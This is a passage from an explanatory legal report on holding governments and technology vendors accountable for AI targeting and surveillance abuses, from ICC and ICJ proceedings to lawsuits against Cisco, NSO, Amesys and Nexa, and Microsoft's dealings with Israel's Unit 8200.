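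The sanctions also threatened people who gave the court evidence. Hurowitz (2026), in *Why a Case Against ICC Sanctions Is a Major Victory for Palestine*, reports that on 23 November a federal judge barred the government from punishing Americans for sharing evidence of Israeli war crimes with the ICC. Earlier rulings had protected only the people who sued. An American engineer who knows how an Israeli targeting tool works would now face less risk of sanctions, but could still be prosecuted or sued for disclosing secrets.

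On 19 November, the leaders of the United States, Russia and China jointly declared that the International Criminal Court (ICC) should not abuse its jurisdiction. The court has issued a warrant for one of them, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin. According to a Palestinian research paper reported in Safa's *ورقة بحثية* (2026), the declaration does not change the legal status of the warrants. That seems right, since three non-members cannot cancel an order by the court's judges, but their hostility may make members less willing to carry it out.

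### The prosecutor's policy on cyber-enabled crimes

The ICC prosecutor's office issued its policy on cyber-enabled crimes on 3 December 2025. According to a summary by the American Society of International Law, the office considers that people can commit any crime in the court's jurisdiction wholly or partly by cyber means. Prosecutors would still have to prove every element of the crime. The policy also commits the office to improving how it collects, authenticates and protects digital evidence.

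The office recognises that AI could facilitate international crimes and says it needs to understand how autonomous systems affect responsibility, but the policy sets no rule for deciding who is guilty. As CADE's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes* notes, the policy does not expand the court's jurisdiction. It also does not bind the judges.

Commenters on an earlier draft asked for more detail. The NUS Centre for International Law in Singapore pointed out that armies were already using AI decision-support systems in situations under ICC investigation, and that prosecutors needed techniques for investigating these systems. In the ICC Bar Association's *Position Paper*, a working group welcomed the draft's coverage of AI but asked for more on attribution and command responsibility when nobody can see how a system reached its output.

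The policy could still help an investigation. If the office follows it, prosecutors should ask for the targeting system's logs along with bomb fragments and witness statements.

### The International Court of Justice and Gaza

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) hears disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, often through a clause in a treaty. South Africa sued Israel under the Genocide Convention in December 2023. In January 2024, the court ordered Israel to take all measures within its power to prevent genocidal acts and to let in humanitarian aid. It issued further orders in March and May. These orders are provisional and do not decide whether Israel committed genocide, which Israel denies. Israel's written defence was not due until 2026, so a judgment is probably years away.

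The court's 2024 orders do not discuss AI targeting. South Africa filed its main written case in October 2024, but the court has kept it confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much it relies on Lavender or The Gospel.

Evidence about the software could help either side. Genocide requires intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group, in whole or in part. If a state has not declared that intent, the court will infer it from a pattern of conduct only when no other inference is reasonable. Israel could argue that a tool for finding Hamas members shows it was trying to attack fighters. South Africa could point to the permitted civilian deaths and the officers' testimony that they expected to kill families. That evidence may be enough to prove violations of the law of war but not genocide.

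The January order also requires Israel to preserve evidence related to the allegations. This arguably covers targeting files and software logs, which the army could otherwise delete long before a judgment. However, the court has no police to search a military server, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto action to enforce a judgment.

An assisting state can also face a claim at the ICJ. Nicaragua sued Germany in March 2024 over its support for Israel, including arms exports. The following month, the court refused to issue emergency orders but did not dismiss the case. No such case is likely over Minab, because Iran would need a treaty that gives the court jurisdiction over the United States. The United States has not accepted the clause in the Genocide Convention that South Africa relies on.

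### Voluntary payments to families

Governments sometimes pay victims' families without a court case. In 2019, Congress authorised the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on payments for deaths, injuries and property damage caused by US military operations. Under that law, a payment is not an admission of any legal obligation to compensate. A commander must judge the recipient to be friendly to the United States, which could exclude families in Iran.

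A state generally owes no compensation for a lawful attack, even one that kills civilians. Paying voluntarily, without accepting liability, lets the army help the victims' families without first deciding whether it broke the law. It also avoids an admission that other claimants could use in court.

For a family, a payment may be quicker and more certain than a lawsuit, but the government decides the amount. If the Pentagon spent a full year's allowance on Minab, it would pay about $19,000 for each of the 156 people on the prosecutor's list. The families would have no right to a larger amount, an apology or an explanation.

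The bin Ali Jaber family says that in 2014 a Yemeni security official gave a relative a plastic bag containing $100,000 in US banknotes and said the money came from the United States. When the family sued in Washington the following year, they asked for a declaration that the strike had been unlawful and did not seek money.

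## Suing and prosecuting technology companies

Governments can often claim immunity when the people they harm take them to court, but the companies that sell them software usually cannot. Many vendors also have money and offices in countries with independent courts. Victims have therefore pursued companies that supplied surveillance tools to China, Libya and Egypt, through civil suits in the United States and criminal complaints in France. None of these cases has produced a judgment that a vendor was complicit in torture. The best-known case, against the American company Cisco, failed in June 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the victims had no right to sue.

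### The allegations against Cisco

Falun Gong is a spiritual movement that China banned in 1999. In 2011, practitioners and relatives of practitioners filed a lawsuit in California against Cisco, which makes networking equipment, and two of its executives. They alleged that Cisco had designed much of the Golden Shield, a police surveillance network, and that officials had used it to find and torture Falun Gong members.

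Justice Sonia Sotomayor set out the allegations, which the courts had to assume were true at this stage, in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026). According to the complaint, Chinese engineers lacked the expertise to build the network, so the Communist Party invited American companies to submit proposals. In its marketing in China, Cisco promised to tailor the system to the party's aims, including the *douzheng*, or violent struggle, against Falun Gong. After Cisco won the work, its engineers in the United States built software that analysed patterns of internet use to identify individual practitioners. Engineers in San Jose continued to support and upgrade the system. Cisco later added video surveillance which, combined with facial recognition, helped police identify people at protests.

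The claimants also linked the network to their own injuries. They said officials had used information stored in it, including details about their families, to threaten them during sessions meant to make them renounce their beliefs.

Cisco denies the allegations and has said that it sold China the same standard equipment it sells elsewhere and did not customize it for repression. A Cisco presentation leaked in 2008 listed combating Falun Gong among the Golden Shield's goals. Cisco told a Senate hearing that the slide quoted Chinese officials and did not reflect the company's views. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which supported Cisco in court, stresses that US Commerce Department rules permitted the sales.

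No court has decided which account is true, and no jury has examined what Cisco built. A judge dismissed the suit in 2014, an appeals court revived most of it in 2023, and the Supreme Court heard it in April 2026. The parties spent 15 years arguing about whether the claimants could sue.

### The Supreme Court's ruling

The main claim relied on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear a foreigner's civil claim over a wrong that violates international law. But the statute does not create a cause of action, the legal right to sue over a particular kind of wrong. Lawyers rarely used the statute until 1980, when an appeals court let foreign claimants sue a foreign official for torture.

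In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court allowed judges to recognise new causes of action in rare cases. A claimant had to show that the international rule was definite and widely accepted, and that a court could prudently act without Congress. The appeals court in the Cisco case thought that a claim for aiding and abetting could pass both tests.

On 23 June 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three. Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion reasons as follows.

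1. Creating a right to sue is a job for Congress. Under the court's recent decisions, judges must refrain if there is even one sound reason to think that Congress might not want the claim.
2. Claims under the Alien Tort Statute always supply such a reason, because they affect foreign policy. Even a suit against an American company usually requires a judge to examine what a foreign government did.
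3. Congress has also passed a narrower law on torture, which is a second reason to leave the matter alone.
4. Judges can therefore never create a new cause of action under the statute. If nobody can sue over the main violation, nobody can sue a company for assisting it.

The majority still allowed suits under the statute for three kinds of wrong that lawyers recognised in the eighteenth century: attacks on ambassadors, violations of safe conducts, and piracy. Torture victims could not sue under it.

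The narrower law, the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, allows suits against an individual who "subjects" someone to torture under a foreign state's authority. One of the Falun Gong claimants, a US citizen, used it to sue the two executives. The court held that the act does not cover aiding and abetting. It reasoned that to "subject" people to torture means to cause them to undergo it, whereas a helper may be several steps removed, and that the act never mentions aiding and abetting. Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson agreed with this result, so the vote on this law was eight to one.

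Sotomayor argued that courts should consider foreign policy case by case. Congress and several administrations had already condemned China's treatment of Falun Gong, and the United States had sanctioned Chinese officials over it. China was not a party and had not objected, though it had in an earlier case. She also noted that Cisco did not dispute that international law prohibits aiding and abetting the abuses in question.

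Sotomayor's evidence makes it doubtful that this suit would have damaged relations with China much. But the executive branch sided with Cisco, and the majority's main point was that courts should not make such predictions at all. Her historical argument is a better answer to that point. Everyone on the court accepts that judges may hear the three old claims without a separate act of Congress, so the majority had to explain why judges may not hear others. It replied that lawyers in 1789 believed judges discovered such claims rather than created them. That explains the exception for the three claims, but it means the statute the First Congress passed now has almost no effect.

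### First effects of the ruling

The court gave business groups the broad rule they had wanted, which bars aiding-and-abetting claims under the Alien Tort Statute. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* records that the Chamber had urged this rule. Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Puts Curbs on Human-Rights Suits in Cisco Win* (2026) reports that Cisco had asked for it too, while the claimants' lawyers argued that Congress meant the 1789 statute to include such claims. Supporters of the ruling are reasonably concerned that a supplier could face years of litigation over how a distant customer used a lawful product.

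But the court could have protected ordinary suppliers by requiring strong evidence of customization or intent. Instead, its rule gives a company that deliberately builds a tool for persecution the same protection as one that sells standard routers. Sotomayor called the decision "yet another low point in this Court's esteem for its precedents".

Victims may also get less from settlements. Few won at trial under the Alien Tort Statute, but some companies paid millions of dollars to end a case. *U.S. Supreme Court closes the door on aiding-and-abetting liability* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, predicts that such payments may decrease because the underlying claims are weaker.

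The military contractor CACI has already tried to use the Cisco ruling to overturn a verdict. In November 2024, a jury awarded $42 million to three Iraqis who had sued the company over abuse at Abu Ghraib prison. An appeals panel accepted their claims under the Alien Tort Statute. In a July brief, CACI (2026) asked the appeals court to rehear the case and order its dismissal, arguing that the trial court had no jurisdiction under the Cisco ruling. The Supreme Court majority had written that only future claimants could have relied on the old law, and that they surely were not doing so, but the three Iraqis had relied on it for years and won.

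### What claimants can still use in the United States

| Law | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Alien Tort Statute | Attacks on ambassadors, violations of safe conducts, piracy | Excludes torture and persecution |
| Torture Victim Protection Act | Torture and killing under a foreign state's authority | Applies to individuals, not companies, and excludes mere helpers |
| Ordinary tort law, state or foreign | Injury, false imprisonment, wrongful death | Short deadlines, and judges may send the case abroad |
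| Anti-Terrorism Act | Knowing help for attacks by designated terrorist groups | Protects US nationals only |
| Trafficking law | Knowingly profiting from a venture that uses forced labour | Does not cover detention or torture alone |
| Computer hacking law | Access to a computer without permission | Selling police a database is not hacking |
| Illinois biometric privacy law | Taking face or fingerprint data without consent | Exempts contractors working for state and local agencies |

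Ordinary tort law is probably the most useful of these for people harmed abroad. In June 2024, a Florida jury ordered the banana company Chiquita to pay $38.3 million to the families of eight men killed by Colombian paramilitaries that the company had financed. The jury applied Colombian law, so the families did not need the Alien Tort Statute. They also had unusually good evidence, because Chiquita had pleaded guilty in 2007 to paying the group. Indonesian villagers sued Exxon Mobil in 2001 over abuses by soldiers guarding its gas plant, but did not get a settlement until 2023.

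People injured in China would struggle to repeat this. They would have to sue in time and persuade an American judge not to send the case to a Chinese court. They might also have to rely on Chinese law, under which the police may have acted legally.

The Anti-Terrorism Act is the only law in the table that expressly allows damages for aiding and abetting, and the Supreme Court has interpreted it narrowly. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack argued that Twitter had helped the group by letting it use the platform. The court unanimously disagreed, largely because Twitter had treated the group like any other user. A cloud company would similarly argue that it treated an army renting its standard servers like any other customer.

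US state privacy laws have had some success against Clearview AI, a facial recognition vendor that collected billions of face pictures from the internet and sold police access to them. In 2025, a judge approved a settlement that gave the people in a nationwide class action a stake then worth about $52 million, or 23 per cent of the company. They had to prove only that Clearview had taken their data unlawfully, not that a false match had led to anyone's arrest.

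### WhatsApp against NSO Group

NSO Group's loss to WhatsApp in a hacking case is the clearest courtroom defeat for a surveillance vendor. NSO, an Israeli company, sells governments spyware called Pegasus, which can take over a phone and read its messages. Pegasus is not mainly an AI product. In 2019, NSO used WhatsApp's servers to deliver Pegasus to about 1,400 users, including journalists and human rights activists. WhatsApp sued in California that October.

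NSO says it sells only to vetted governments, to fight terrorism and serious crime, and it argued that their immunity from lawsuits also covered it. The courts rejected that argument because NSO is a private company. In December 2024, a judge found NSO liable for hacking and breaking WhatsApp's terms of service. The judge also penalized the company for failing to hand over the Pegasus source code properly. In May 2025, a jury awarded WhatsApp about $168 million, nearly all of it punitive damages.

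In October 2025, the judge capped the punitive damages at nine times the compensation of $444,719, which cut the total award to about $4.4 million. She also permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp. That could hurt the company more than the damages, though Pegasus can still attack phones by other routes.

WhatsApp had advantages that a torture victim lacks. It could show from its own servers what NSO had done, and it could afford more than five years of litigation. It could also sue under the hacking statute without proving what any government did with the stolen messages. But the verdict compensated WhatsApp, not the people whose phones NSO's customers had hacked.

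People targeted with spyware have made slower progress in court. Journalists at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, sued NSO Group in California in 2022 over infections of their phones with its Pegasus spyware. A judge dismissed the case in 2024 because he thought it belonged in another country, and an appeals court told him in July 2025 to reconsider.

### The French cases against Amesys and Nexa

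In France, a company can be prosecuted for complicity in torture, so claimants do not need a law like the Alien Tort Statute. Victims and human rights groups can join a case as civil parties and ask an investigating judge to open an inquiry even if the prosecutor objects. That happened in the case of Amesys, a French company that signed a contract in 2007 to supply Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya with Eagle, a system that intercepted and analysed internet communications.

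TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2026* (2026) reports that two human rights groups filed a complaint in October 2011. The Paris prosecutor saw insufficient grounds to investigate, but a judge opened an investigation in May 2012. Six Libyan victims joined the case over the next few years. In March 2016, dozens of documents from Gaddafi's security services surfaced, reportedly showing that the services had used the company's technology to track, arrest and torture opponents.

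In 2021, judges charged Amesys, two executives and two employees with complicity in torture. Such a charge requires serious or consistent evidence that the accused took part. In 2022, an appeals court upheld the charges against the company and the executives but annulled those against the employees.

The parties then argued over whether an expert should examine what Eagle could do. The investigating judges thought this unnecessary, but the defence and the prosecutor appealed, and the higher court ordered some of the work. The expert reported in March 2025, and the judges closed the investigation on 18 September 2025. In April 2026, the prosecutor had still not made a recommendation, and the judges had not decided whether to hold a trial.

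Amesys says it complied with the law and made the deal when Western governments were rebuilding relations with Gaddafi. That context is relevant to what its managers expected in 2007, but it is a weaker defence for any help they gave after learning how Libya was using the system.

The second case concerns Nexa Technologies and surveillance equipment sold to Egypt. *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges* (Elzas, 2021) reports that judges charged three current and former Nexa executives, along with Philippe Vannier, who had run Amesys until 2010. They charged Nexa itself that October. According to *French technology firm Nexa indicted* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2021), Nexa's product Cerebro can track a target's electronic communications in real time.

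Nexa Technologies (2024) disputes this. It says it sold Egypt a passive tool that recorded which internet address connected to which server, without showing the content of messages or a precise location. It also says French export officials reviewed the sale and did not refuse it. The company says an appeals court dropped the charge for these reasons, but this is its own explanation of the ruling. Nobody has reported a trial, though the inquiry continued into 2023, when investigators heard a key witness, according to TRIAL International's *Universal Jurisdiction Annual Review 2024* (2024).

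Even if Nexa's description is right, Cerebro could have helped the police, because a record that someone's computer connects to a banned website every evening may be enough to make that person a suspect. But it would be harder to prove that the tool contributed substantially to a particular arrest.

Both Nexa and Cisco's supporters cite export rules. A licence or exemption is evidence that officials considered a sale acceptable at the time, but it does not prove they knew everything the vendor knew. It also has little bearing on technical support the vendor provided years later.

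The International Federation for Human Rights (FIDH), which filed the complaints, called the 2021 charges a considerable step forward because judges had accepted that a surveillance company could be an accomplice. That is fair, but the French route has been almost as slow as the American one. A French complaint against a foreign vendor over Xinjiang could also face an objection over jurisdiction. French judges dismissed a complaint that accused clothing companies of profiting from Uyghur forced labour after the prosecutor argued that the judges lacked jurisdiction, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in February 2025.

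### Parent companies in Canada and Britain

Canadian and British courts have been more willing than the US Supreme Court to let foreign victims sue a company in its home country, though the leading Canadian and British cases concern mines.

Nevsun Resources, based in Vancouver, part-owned a mine in Eritrea where workers said they had been conscripts forced to work under threat of torture. Nevsun denied it. In February 2020, the Supreme Court of Canada ruled five to four that the workers' claims could proceed, including those based directly on customary international law. The majority reasoned that this law is part of Canadian law, so it might bind companies without a statute creating a right to sue. Barrett's opinion took nearly the opposite view. The Canadian court did not find Nevsun liable, and the company settled that year for an undisclosed sum.

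In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), about 1,800 Zambian villagers sued a copper mine's operator and its British parent, Vedanta, alleging that the mine had poisoned their water. The UK Supreme Court let the case proceed under ordinary negligence law. A parent is not liable just because it owns a subsidiary, but it may owe a duty to people nearby if it takes over, supervises or advises on the relevant part of the business. Vedanta had published group-wide environmental standards and said it enforced them. The company settled in 2021 without admitting liability.

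No Canadian or British court is publicly known to have held a surveillance vendor liable under either precedent. *Vedanta* would help claimants if a British company's foreign subsidiary ran a police database and the parent supervised its safeguards. It fits an ordinary sale badly, because the vendor does not manage the police force that buys its product. It could also discourage parent companies from supervising their subsidiaries closely, since a company that publishes no safeguards is harder to sue for failing to apply them.

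*Nevsun* is closer to the Cisco case, because the workers accused the company of complicity in what a government did. A Canadian vendor that tailored software for persecution might face a similar claim, but the court did not decide how complicity would work. In Britain, people have sued governments over their use of spyware. In 2022, the High Court allowed Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist living in London, to sue Saudi Arabia over an alleged Pegasus infection.

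### Warnings to Microsoft and Google

Lawyers have begun preparing for claims over Gaza. In May 2026, Abolitionist Law Center's *Google LLC Provided With Notice Of Legal Exposure* (2026) put Google on notice that its work for Israel could make it liable. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announces a second warning to Microsoft, sent on 7 December 2026, a year after the first. The groups want Microsoft to publish its full findings on its contracts with Unit 8200, investigate its other Israeli government contracts, and end any that may contribute to violations.

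These letters do not start a lawsuit, but they could matter in one, because a company that renews a contract after receiving a detailed warning will find it harder to claim ignorance. They do not prove the allegations. Microsoft said in May 2025 that its reviews had found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its cloud or AI products to target or harm people in Gaza. It also said that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers. Later that year, it cut off some services to Israeli military intelligence. This undermines its earlier reassurance, although using the services to store surveillance data is not the same as using them to choose targets.

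A separate complaint to the Dutch privacy regulator relies on more specific evidence. It cites internal technical logs that show Microsoft servers in the Netherlands supporting an app Palestinians use to apply for Israeli permits, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military permit app*.

Palantir's work has also led to lawsuits, some of them against its customers. In April 2026, the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) sued the Trump administration for records of how federal agencies use Palantir's systems to handle personal data. A victory would produce documents but no damages. Those documents could show whether Palantir only supplied the software or helped officials decide whom to look for, which any later suit against the company would need to establish.

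### Evidence of customization, knowledge and continued support

Legal systems define complicity differently, but a claimant against a vendor will usually need much the same evidence.

| What the claimant must show | Strong evidence | Weak evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Customization | A design document or feature made to find the persecuted group | An invoice for standard equipment |
| Knowledge | Internal messages, or a detailed warning that reached managers | General news reports of repression |
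| Continued support | Dated upgrades and repairs after the warning | A single sale before the abuse began |
| A link to the harm | Police files that show the system led officers to the claimant | Proof that the police owned the system |

A hypothetical company sells a police force standard software for searching camera footage. It knows that the government is authoritarian but has no information about this force. Two years later, a former officer sends the company's managers files showing that the police use the software to find members of a religious minority, whom they then torture. The company keeps repairing the system. In the fourth year, it adds a tool that recognises the minority's religious dress, at the police's request.

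There is little case against the company at the time of the first sale. Once its managers have read the files, they know about the crimes, and each repair may count as assistance. They could still argue that they would have made the same repairs for any customer. That defence is much weaker for the new tool, because its purpose is obvious and the managers already knew what the police did to the people the system found.

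The claimants in the Cisco case alleged all of this: tailored software, internal files that described Falun Gong in the party's own hostile terms, years of upgrades, and the use of stored data during torture. If a jury had believed them, their case would have been much stronger than one based on selling routers. But sales brochures and presentations may exaggerate what a product does, so a claimant would also want the source code and contracts, or an independent technical examination like the one the French court ordered.

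The evidence against NSO was strong because the company had built and run the method of attack, so it could hardly present itself as a distant supplier. According to WhatsApp's court filings, NSO employees testified that a customer only had to enter a phone number, and NSO's system did the rest. The filings also state that NSO kept using WhatsApp to install Pegasus after WhatsApp had sued.

Technical evidence can also implicate the wrong company, as the inactive Face++ code in China's IJOP app might have done. Support records are more reliable because they show who asked for a change, which engineer made it, and when. The vendor usually holds these records, and in the United States, a claimant normally cannot demand them until a judge has let the case proceed.

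## Acting on companies through regulators, trade controls and investors

A claimant who sues a vendor may wait years before a judge lets them see the vendor's records. Regulators, trade ministries, investors and a company's own staff can act sooner, including over harm no court has examined. Their speed and their power to compel a company vary widely.

| Lever | Who can use it | Speed in a leading case | The most it can do |
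|---|---|---|---|
| Public and staff pressure | Journalists, employees, campaigners | Microsoft cut some services 50 days after the main press report | Persuade a company to end a contract |
| Privacy regulator | The regulator, often after a complaint | Britain fined Clearview AI in 2022, and the two sides were still in court in late 2025 | Fines, and orders to stop or delete data |
| Trade listing | A government | The US listing of Hikvision took effect within days | Cut off American parts and software |
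| OECD complaint | Unions, campaign groups, affected people | About two years for Gamma International | A published finding and advice |
| Investor action | Shareholders | One vote a year, though a fund can sell at any time | An advisory vote or a sale of shares |

### The UN Guiding Principles

The usual standard for judging a company's conduct is the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the principles, a company should respect human rights even where the local government does not. It does this through due diligence, a continuing process with four steps. For a company that rents out cloud servers, they might work like this:

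1. Assess the risks. Before signing a contract, the company asks who will use the servers, whose data they will hold, and how the customer could misuse them.
2. Act on the findings. Somebody with enough authority restricts the service or turns the customer down.
3. Track the results. The company checks whether its restrictions work, and listens to the people affected.
4. Report. It publishes enough for outsiders to judge its response.

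What the company owes after something goes wrong depends on its connection to the harm.

| Connection | Example | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|
| It causes the harm | It copies people's photographs without a lawful basis | Stop, and provide a remedy |
| It contributes to the harm | It tailors software to help police find a persecuted minority | Stop its part, press the customer to stop, and help provide a remedy |
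| Its product is directly linked to the harm | A customer misuses a standard service against the company's rules | Press the customer to stop, and consider ending the contract |

The difference between contributing to a harm and being linked to it matters most to victims, because a company that is only linked does not owe them a remedy. In 2017 advice about banks, OHCHR said that a linked company that knows about the harm and fails to act may come to contribute to it.

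### Microsoft and Unit 8200

+972 Magazine published *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* on 6 August 2025 as part of a joint investigation with Local Call and the Guardian. It draws on leaked Microsoft documents and interviews with 11 sources from Microsoft and Israeli intelligence. According to the sources, Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure, let Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, store the phone calls of millions of people in Gaza and the West Bank. The unit had previously been able to store the calls of tens of thousands of Palestinian suspects.

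The project followed a meeting in late 2021 between the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella. Engineers from both sides then built a separate, customised area within Azure. By July 2025, Microsoft's Dutch servers held about 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. That figure is an upper limit for the part of the unit's archive held there, because dozens of other Israeli army units also rent Microsoft's servers.

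Three intelligence sources said officers had used the archive to plan air strikes in Gaza, and several said it had saved Israeli lives by preventing attacks. One officer said that when the army wanted to arrest someone in the West Bank but lacked a good enough reason, it searched the recordings for an excuse.

Microsoft replied that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity and that it had not known of any surveillance of civilians. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had ever worked with it on storing or processing data. Seven weeks later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including evidence that the Israeli defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services (Smith, 2025, *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*). Microsoft disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, citing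 its terms of service, which forbid mass surveillance of civilians.

Staff had been protesting for more than a year by then, and 60 investors had written to the company in July. A review that Microsoft (2025) published in May had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The evidence was the main thing that changed between May and September. Smith acknowledged that the Guardian had sources with information Microsoft could not get, because the company does not look at customers' content. Protest alone had not been enough, though it may have made Microsoft more willing to act on the leak.

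The review had the same limitation, because investigators from the law firm Covington & Burling examined Microsoft's emails, accounts and other business records, but never the stored files. They could show how much storage the ministry used, but not whose calls were stored or whether a recording had led to a strike. A company that promises never to read its customers' files will struggle to keep a promise to detect surveillance hidden in them.

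The decision probably did not protect many Palestinians. According to Guardian reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Amazon did not comment. A senior Israeli defence source told The Jerusalem Post that the cut-off was not harming military operations. That source had an interest in playing down the damage, but Unit 8200 would have lost little if it had already copied the files elsewhere.

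Microsoft also kept most of its relationship with the ministry. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, published in June 2026, confirms that the company still provides software, professional services, cloud storage and AI services, including translation. It also helps protect Israeli networks from attack. Microsoft promised to review national security contracts more strictly before signing them, and to check existing contracts when circumstances change. Employees can now report concerns anonymously. These measures address the first and third steps of due diligence, both of which had failed.

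The fourth step remains weak. In the five-page summary, Microsoft does not say whether it contributed to the surveillance or was only linked to it. It describes a "standard commercial relationship", which suggests only a link. If its engineers built a special system for the unit and managers in Israel could guess what it was for, as the +972 sources say, Microsoft probably contributed and owes the people affected a remedy. It has not announced one. *When Data Retention Kills Civilians* (Katsoni, 2026) treats the archive's role in unlawful detentions and civilian deaths as established, but cites press investigations for this and does not independently confirm it.

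The summary also does not mention the company's Israeli staff. Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry*, report that the inquiry examined whether some employees in Tel Aviv had felt torn between the company and the army. The head of the Israeli business and several other managers left in 2026. EFF, an American digital rights group, objected that the public should not have to infer a connection between the business head's departure and the investigation.

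### Protests and the complaint in Ireland

In August 2025, employees and activists set up a camp at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, and some later occupied Smith's office. Microsoft fired four workers over the protests. A year later, according to KIRO 7's *One year after protest, organizers say Microsoft still needs to cut ties* (2026), the organisers still wanted the company to end its work for the Israeli military altogether. Employees have knowledge and access that outsiders lack, but the company can fire them. Anonymous reporting is safer for them, but the company then decides what to do with the report.

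A regulator could force Microsoft to disclose more. In December 2025, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties and the campaign group Eko asked the Data Protection Commission to investigate Microsoft, whose European headquarters are in Ireland. The Irish Times' *Complaint filed against Microsoft Ireland alleging it facilitated mass processing* (2025) reports that the complaint included internal Microsoft files. The people represented in the complaint include residents of Gaza, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL files Gaza complaint against Microsoft* (2025).

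Bloomberg's *Microsoft Helped Israel Hide Illegal Tracking, Activists Say* (2025) reports the complaint's allegation, based on employees' accounts, that Microsoft helped remove evidence of the surveillance from European data centres. Microsoft said that the customer owned the data and chose to move it, and that the transfer did not impede its investigation. The transfer may not have impeded that investigation, since the investigators never intended to open the files, but a regulator might have wanted to open them. An early order to preserve the data would have been more useful to the people in the recordings than cutting off the customer after the data had been moved.

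The Irish regulator told AFP (2025) that the complaint was "currently under assessment", and no decision has been reported since. If the regulator finds a violation, it can order a company to stop processing the data and fine it up to 4 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue. Microsoft has offices and assets in Ireland, so the regulator could collect the fine. Microsoft could argue that it only stored data for a foreign state's security services, whose activities European privacy law does not govern.

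According to Anadolu, Amnesty International's Security Lab independently reviewed the whistleblower records in the later Dutch complaint, which concerns Israel's permit app. This review makes the records harder to dismiss. The app apparently still depends on Microsoft's Dutch servers, so an order to stop could have an immediate effect, although Israel could again move to another provider.

### Fines that Clearview AI has not paid

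Under the UN principles, Clearview AI itself causes a privacy harm when it takes photographs of people's faces from the internet. European privacy law treats face templates as especially sensitive data, and regulators found that Clearview had no lawful basis for creating them.

| Country | Year of fine | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Britain | 2022 | £7.5 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
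| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |

The EU penalties come to about €96 million, and Clearview is not publicly known to have paid any of it. The company is American and says it has no offices or customers in the EU, so European regulators have nothing to seize. American courts generally do not enforce foreign fines. The Dutch regulator said in 2024 that it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally responsible. In October 2025, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, who could be arrested if they travelled to Europe.

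In Britain, Clearview argued that the regulator had no power over it. A tribunal agreed in 2023 because the company's customers were foreign police and government agencies, whose work British data protection law did not cover. In October 2025, a higher tribunal reversed that decision. It held that a private company cannot avoid the law just because it serves foreign governments, and sent the case back for a ruling on the rest of Clearview's appeal. The decision doesn't bind Irish regulators, but its reasoning would undermine the argument that Microsoft was only storing data for a foreign state.

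Regulators have more success with customers in their own country, who cannot claim to be outside its jurisdiction. In 2021, Sweden's privacy regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. Such fines protect people from searches by their own police, but their faces stay in Clearview's database, where American officers can still find them.

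American cases have changed Clearview's business more than the European fines have. In 2022, it settled a suit by the ACLU under Illinois's biometric privacy law and agreed not to sell its face database to most private companies in the United States. It also agreed to stop serving police in Illinois for five years. A later class settlement gave people in the database a 23 per cent stake in Clearview but did not restrict its business. More than 20 state attorneys general objected to the settlement, partly for that reason. The stake allowed Clearview to offer compensation despite having little cash, but the people who received it now gain financially if the company sells more searches.

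### The trade listing of Hikvision and SenseTime

In October 2019, the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations on its Entity List over abuses in Xinjiang. American firms need a licence to export goods, software or technology to anyone on the list. Twenty were police bodies and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua and the facial recognition developers SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu. Human Rights Watch had found inactive code from Megvii's Face++ in the IJOP app. Hikvision and SenseTime opposed the decision and denied wrongdoing.

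A listing is quick because officials don't have to prove a crime in court. But it restricts what a company can buy, not what it can sell. The companies also had warning, and Hikvision stockpiled components and looked for Chinese replacements.

| Hikvision | 2018 | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue (billion yuan) | 49.8 | 81.4 | 92.5 |
| Net profit (billion yuan) | 11.4 | 16.8 | 12.0 |

Hikvision kept growing after the listing, but more slowly. Its revenue rose by 86 per cent between 2018 and 2024, after growing nearly sevenfold in the previous six years, and its profit was barely higher in 2024 than in 2018. The restrictions may explain part of the slowdown. Other causes include weaker spending by Chinese local governments and later bans on Hikvision equipment in the United States and elsewhere. SenseTime had to postpone its initial public offering in December 2021, when the US Treasury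 barred Americans from investing in it, but it went public in Hong Kong later that month and raised about $740 million.

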